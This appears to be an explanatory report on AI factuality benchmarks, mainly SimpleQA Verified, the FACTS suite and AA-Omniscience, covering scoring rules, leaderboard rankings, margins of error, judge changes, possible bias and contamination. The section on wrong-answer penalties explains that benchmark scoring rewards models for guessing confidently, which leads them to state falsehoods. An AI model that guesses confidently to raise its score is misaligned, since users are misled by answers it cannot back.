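The F1-score gives some credit for declining to answer. On plain accuracy, which gives none, Claude Opus 4 would trail GPT-4o by 15 points instead of 6.6. But the threshold for guessing depends on the model's own score, which gives weaker models a stronger incentive to guess. This is hard to justify, since a wrong answer does the same harm whichever model gives it.

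FACTS Parametric gives even less credit for declining, because its main measure is plain accuracy, which a guess can raise but never lower. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and also report F1-scores. o3 had higher accuracy than GPT-5, 57.0% to 55.7%, but GPT-5 had the higher F1-score, 59.7 to 57.6. GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions, while o3 declined only 1.9%.

### Should wrong answers cost points?

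Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that scoring rules like these help explain why models confidently state falsehoods. Developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

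Their solution is to put a confidence target, t, in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a target of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, and at 90% it loses nine.

Kalai and colleagues want the target stated openly because no single policy is best for every penalty. If the penalty for an error isn't stated, part of the score depends on whether the developer guessed it correctly. This is a problem for SimpleQA Verified. When Epoch AI asked the questions without further instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%.

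Since August 2026, Epoch AI has instead told models that there is no penalty for a wrong answer and asked for their best guess, and it reports plain accuracy. Across the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores better compare what models can recall, but they no longer measure whether models decline questions they can't answer correctly.

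Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) instead penalized wrong answers in *AA-Omniscience*. Their test, from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, had 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models were told to answer only if they were confident. The score was the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, an idea taken from the SimpleQA paper.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. When GPT-5 did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time rather than declining to answer.

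A penalty can favor a model that declines to answer, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. On SimpleQA Verified, the same penalty would put it fifth, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4. The F1-score avoids this problem by ranking such a model last.

The size of the penalty is also a choice. Someone preparing for a pub quiz might want no penalty, but a medical service might want one as high as nine points per error. At nine points, Claude Opus 4 would have come first among the 13 models in Google's evaluation, although nobody had told the models about a penalty when they answered.

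The choice still matters for the latest models. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply an accuracy of only about 59%, but it rarely attempts questions it can't answer correctly.

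Reporting recall and restraint separately is better than hiding the trade-off between them in one number. Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the rate of wrong answers as separate components of its overall index of model ability, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The SimpleQA Verified leaderboard ranks models by F1-score, but Haas and colleagues publish enough figures for readers to look at accuracy and wrong answers separately.

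### Does a wrong answer mean the model lacks the fact?

SimpleQA Verified measures what a model can recall without searching, but a model may have a fact stored in its weights and still fail to produce it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two cases in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study from Google Research and the Technion in Israel. For their main results, they built their own set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, called WikiProfile, rather than using SimpleQA Verified. One of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

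To test whether a model had stored a fact, researchers showed it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the missing part. To test recall, they asked four questions about the fact without showing the text. For example, they asked twice where Oasis first played and twice which band first played at the Boardwalk.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts without reasoning and 11–12% with it. The definitions probably exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model had to pass only one of two storage tests but had to answer all four recall questions correctly. The contrast between common and obscure facts is more convincing. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages, but it could directly recall only 63% of those, compared with 85% of the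 stored facts from popular pages.

SimpleQA Verified also asks about obscure facts, so some of the wrong answers models give are probably failures of recall. The proportion could be quite different from WikiProfile's, though, because not all of the facts in SimpleQA Verified come from Wikipedia, and some may be rarer than any in WikiProfile.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) used SimpleQA Verified to test three models that can answer with reasoning switched on or off. All three did better with reasoning on, even though it cannot add facts to a model's weights. The gain was no larger on the roughly 10% of questions that need several steps, so it probably came from better recall rather than from working out the answer.

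Some of the gain came simply from producing more text. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was then 26.2%, versus 20.6% with reasoning off.

The content of the reasoning also helped. Gekhman and colleagues took the related facts that the model had recalled while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest as a short list with reasoning turned off. The model recovered most of the gain. Recalling related facts can also backfire, because the model was more likely to answer incorrectly when some of those facts were false.

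These results make models on the leaderboard harder to compare. Haas and colleagues ran each model at its standard settings, so o3 reasoned before answering and GPT-4.1 did not. Some of o3's 12-point lead may therefore come from recalling stored facts better rather than from knowing more of them.

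## Which models have ranked highest, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

A Gemini model came first on each leaderboard at launch, and another led Grounding v2 in December 2025. By March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led on grounding. The large gaps between models are mostly real, but some leads at the top are small enough to be due to chance.

### Scores on FACTS Grounding

Jacovi and colleagues published these scores in December 2024, averaged over the three original judges. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

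| Model, December 2024 | FACTS Grounding score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 83.6 ± 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.9 ± 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.0 ± 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.4 ± 1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.8 ± 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74.2 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.0 ± 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 62.0 ± 2.3 |
| o1-preview | 61.7 ± 2.3 |

The next table shows ten of the 15 models in the December 2025 results from Cheng and colleagues. These scores come from the v2 judges, so they are not on the same scale as the 2024 scores.

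| Model, December 2025 | Grounding v2 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 ± 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 61.8 ± 2.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 ± 2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 ± 2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 ± 3.0 |

OpenAI's o-series models, which reason before answering, came last both times. At launch, all three judges ranked o1-mini and o1-preview in the bottom two places on both halves of the test, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. Reasoning alone can't explain their low scores, because GPT-5 also reasons before answering and scored almost twice as high as o3.

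The scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and o4-mini have unusually wide margins of error. About 850 prompts would produce margins of that size, so these two scores may cover only half of the test. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below its predecessor, GPT-5. It also did worse on FACTS Search (62.4% against 77.7%), where it ran fewer searches per question. A lower reasoning setting could explain both results, but the paper's tables indicate a reasoning setting for only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5.1 is worse at grounding or did less reasoning.

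The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked GPT-5.2 first on Grounding on 25 March 2026, with a score of 76.17%. The report is second-hand and describes the FACTS suite as new, although Google had launched it three months earlier.

### Scores on SimpleQA Verified

This table covers the eight models that appear in both the launch results from Haas and colleagues and the later results for FACTS Parametric, Google's other memory test.

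| Model | SimpleQA Verified F1-score, September 2025 | SimpleQA Verified accuracy, September 2025 | FACTS Parametric accuracy, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6 | 55.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 50.9% | 55.7% |
| o3 | 51.9 | 51.6% | 57.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.9 | 39.8% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.2 | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 24.6 | 17.3% | 16.0% |
| o4-mini | 23.4 | 23.0% | 20.4% |
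| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.7 | 12.5% | 20.3% |

The two tests rank these models in the same order by accuracy, except that GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 swap the last two places. Because the tests use different questions and judges, this agreement is good evidence that the broad ranking doesn't depend on one question set. The choice of measure matters more for models with similar scores. As on FACTS Parametric, GPT-5 is ahead of o3 by F1-score but behind it by accuracy.

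In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported accuracies of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on SimpleQA Verified. The Gemini 2.5 Pro figure is 0.8 points lower than the accuracy Haas and colleagues reported in September.

### Where the newest models stand

These standings predate Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they do not show how the strongest models of late 2026 compare.

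Google has also stopped featuring the two tests in some of its main model comparisons. Its table for Gemini 3 Pro included both SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS suite, according to a copy in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). Neither appears in the table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* model card (February 2026) or in the one on its Gemini 4 page, which compares Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon with rivals mainly on coding, computer use, professional work and science.

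Poor results on memory or search probably don't explain why the tests were left out. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led FACTS Parametric with 78.93% and FACTS Search with 85.56%, according to The Aggregate Digest.

Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower. This comparison between two Claude models doesn't show where either ranks on Google's leaderboards.

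### Which leads are larger than chance?

At launch, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash were only 0.7 points apart, well within the ±1.8-point margin of error on each score. Because both models answered the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more precise and could show a real difference even though the margins overlap. But a gap this small would stand out from chance only if the two models had passed and failed almost exactly the same prompts.

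Other details also suggest a tie. Before the eligibility filter, Gemini 1.5 Flash was ahead by 0.2 points. Jacovi and colleagues also used head-to-head comparisons to combine six rankings, one from each judge on each half of the test. The combined order matched the order by average score, but the top two models each ranked above the other in three of the six.

The margin of error for the gap between two models is roughly the square root of the sum of their squared margins. Gemini 2.0 Flash's 4.2-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet exceeded its margin of about 2.6 points, so the lead was real. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.3-point lead in December 2025 also exceeded its margin, about 2.9 points. The next three models were effectively tied. GPT-5.2 later scored only 2 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro, a gap that could be chance.

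Haas and colleagues do not publish margins for SimpleQA Verified. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points

The margin of error for the gap in accuracy between two such models is about 4.4 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 4.4 points above GPT-5's, right at the margin, and 3.7 points above o3's, just within it. Its lead over GPT-5 is more convincing on the original SimpleQA, where it was 4.6 points ahead by F1-score. That benchmark has 4,326 questions, so the margin for a gap in accuracy is only about 2.1 points. The margin for F1-score should be similar, because the two measures are close for models that answer nearly everything. Gemini 3 Pro's 17.6-point improvement in accuracy over Gemini 2.5 Pro is far too large to be chance.

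### Why did the lead differ between the public and private halves?

Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged over the three judges, was much larger on the private half of FACTS Grounding than on the public half.

| Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead | Public half | Private half |
|---|---|---|
| Before the eligibility filter | 2.0 points | 4.8 points |
| After the eligibility filter | 1.0 point | 7.3 points |

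The public prompts were too new for contamination to explain this. The two leads differed by 2.8 points before the filter, which could easily be chance, and by 6.4 points after it, a little more than chance would normally produce.

The filter accounts for most of the change. It lowered the Gemini judge's score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 6.4 points (about 55 answers) on the private half, but by only 1.1 points (about nine answers) on the public half.

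The judges also disagreed about these private answers. The filter discards the same answers for every judge, but it lowered the Claude judge's score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet by only 1.2 points, or about ten answers. So the Claude judge must already have failed at least 45 of the 55 answers that the Gemini judge had passed.

Refusals or blank replies could explain this, because they contain no unsupported claims but don't answer the request. This is only a guess, since Jacovi and colleagues don't describe the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash was already 3.4 points ahead before the filter, so its overall lead doesn't depend on those answers.

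### What happened when the judges changed?

The change from v1 to v2 lowered scores sharply on the same prompts. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page, which cites the 2024 paper for the method, lists a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%. Under v2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, a drop of 13.6 points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, a drop of 15.4 points.

This comparison is approximate. LLM Stats marks all 13 of its scores as self-reported and none as verified. Cheng and colleagues don't say which version of Gemini 2.5 Pro they tested, so it may not be the June preview.

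Still, the judges' measured error rates predict a drop of roughly this size. Under the original judges, a score of 87.8% implies that about 98% of the answers were grounded. The v2 judges would score the same answers at about 77%, because they reject grounded answers more often.

By the same calculation, a model whose answers were all grounded would score only about 78% under v2, so GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro may be close to the highest score the grading allows. The estimate is rough, since it uses only 252 grounded answers and the judges' error rates may differ for newer models. Cheng and colleagues argue that the suite leaves "considerable headroom" because the best model averaged only 69%, but judges' mistakes may account for much of the remaining gap on the grounding test.

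The suite's overall FACTS Score has also been revised, by smaller amounts. In the November 2025 table that Kellogg copied, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.5%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 63.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 50.4% and GPT-5.1 50.8%. Three weeks later, all four scores were 1.3 to 1.7 points lower. Such a uniform drop suggests that the tests or the grading changed rather than the models.

### Does Google's role favour Gemini?

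Google writes the tests, owns Kaggle and often has the leading model. *Google's DeepMind Aims to Fix LLMs' Lying Ways*, an article on the technology site Hackster.io, raised the issue at launch. It described the top three models, all Gemini, as "comfortably above" their rivals. That overstates the lead, since third-placed Gemini 1.5 Pro was only 0.6 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* (2025), a lightly edited AI-generated summary, makes the same objection to the FACTS suite. It credits Google with documenting its methods and keeping some prompts private, but calls for replication by researchers with no ties to AI companies.

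The launch results can be used to check directly whether Google's own judge caused Gemini's lead. The table shows scores averaged across the two halves of the test, after the filter.

| Judge | Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead over GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 points | 7.6 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.9 points | 1.7 points |

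Google's judge gave Gemini 2.0 Flash its smallest lead over GPT-4o. The OpenAI and Anthropic judges each ranked Gemini 2.0 Flash above their own company's model, and it would still be first without the scores from Google's judge. The same check isn't possible for v2 because Cheng and colleagues do not publish each judge's scores.

Several later results were also unfavorable to Google. GPT-5.2 took first place on grounding, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 5.2 points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have done even worse. The Aggregate Digest reported that its FACTS Score was 67.71% in March 2026. That score is the average of four tests, and the model's search and memory scores imply that its grounding and image scores totaled about 106 points, compared with 115 for Gemini 3 Pro in December.

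The newsletter listed 67.71% as the highest FACTS Score, although Gemini 3 Pro had scored 68.8% in December. Kaggle may have rescored or removed Gemini 3 Pro, or the newsletter may have omitted it by mistake, so the comparison between the two models is uncertain.

Google also made FACTS Search especially hard for its own models. It removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search, and built two of the four question sets from questions that Gemini had failed even with search. Among the 15 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro came 13th and Gemini 2.5 Flash last, though Gemini 3 Pro came first.

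Gemini models could still have a subtler advantage. Haas and colleagues thank the entire Gemini Factuality team for its feedback on SimpleQA Verified. People who help build both a model and a test may apply the same ideas about what a good answer looks like to both, which could benefit the model without anyone cheating.

Google also decides how to combine the scores. FACTS Parametric, which gives no credit for declining to answer, makes up a quarter of the FACTS Score. Without it, Claude Opus 4.5 would rise from sixth place to fourth, although Gemini 3 Pro would remain first.

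Google's choice of rivals can also make a lead look larger. Its launch table for Gemini 3 Pro showed a lead of almost 20 points on the FACTS suite over GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Comparing the newest models is reasonable, but the older GPT-5 was a stronger competitor, only 7 points behind Gemini 3 Pro in the December results.

### Independent tests and signs of contamination

Epoch AI reran SimpleQA Verified on its own choice of models and publishes the answers and grading details. But its current scores can't directly confirm Google's F1 ranking, because they measure accuracy when models are told to guess, and Epoch AI has retired its older scores.

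According to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic also used SimpleQA Verified, without search, to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview, but scored the results as correct minus incorrect answers. Anthropic competes with Google, so its use of Google's questions suggests that it considers them useful, though it evidently preferred a scoring rule that penalises errors.

The clearest warning that a model may have trained on the public questions is still Epoch AI's suspicion about Qwen3-Max-Instruct. There is some evidence that Gemini 3 Pro's higher memory scores reflect a real improvement. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 13.2 points on FACTS Parametric, and training on published test questions can't explain that gain, because the model came out in November 2025 and Google published none of those questions until December. The original SimpleQA questions, however, had been online for about a year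 when the model came out, so they could have been in its training data.
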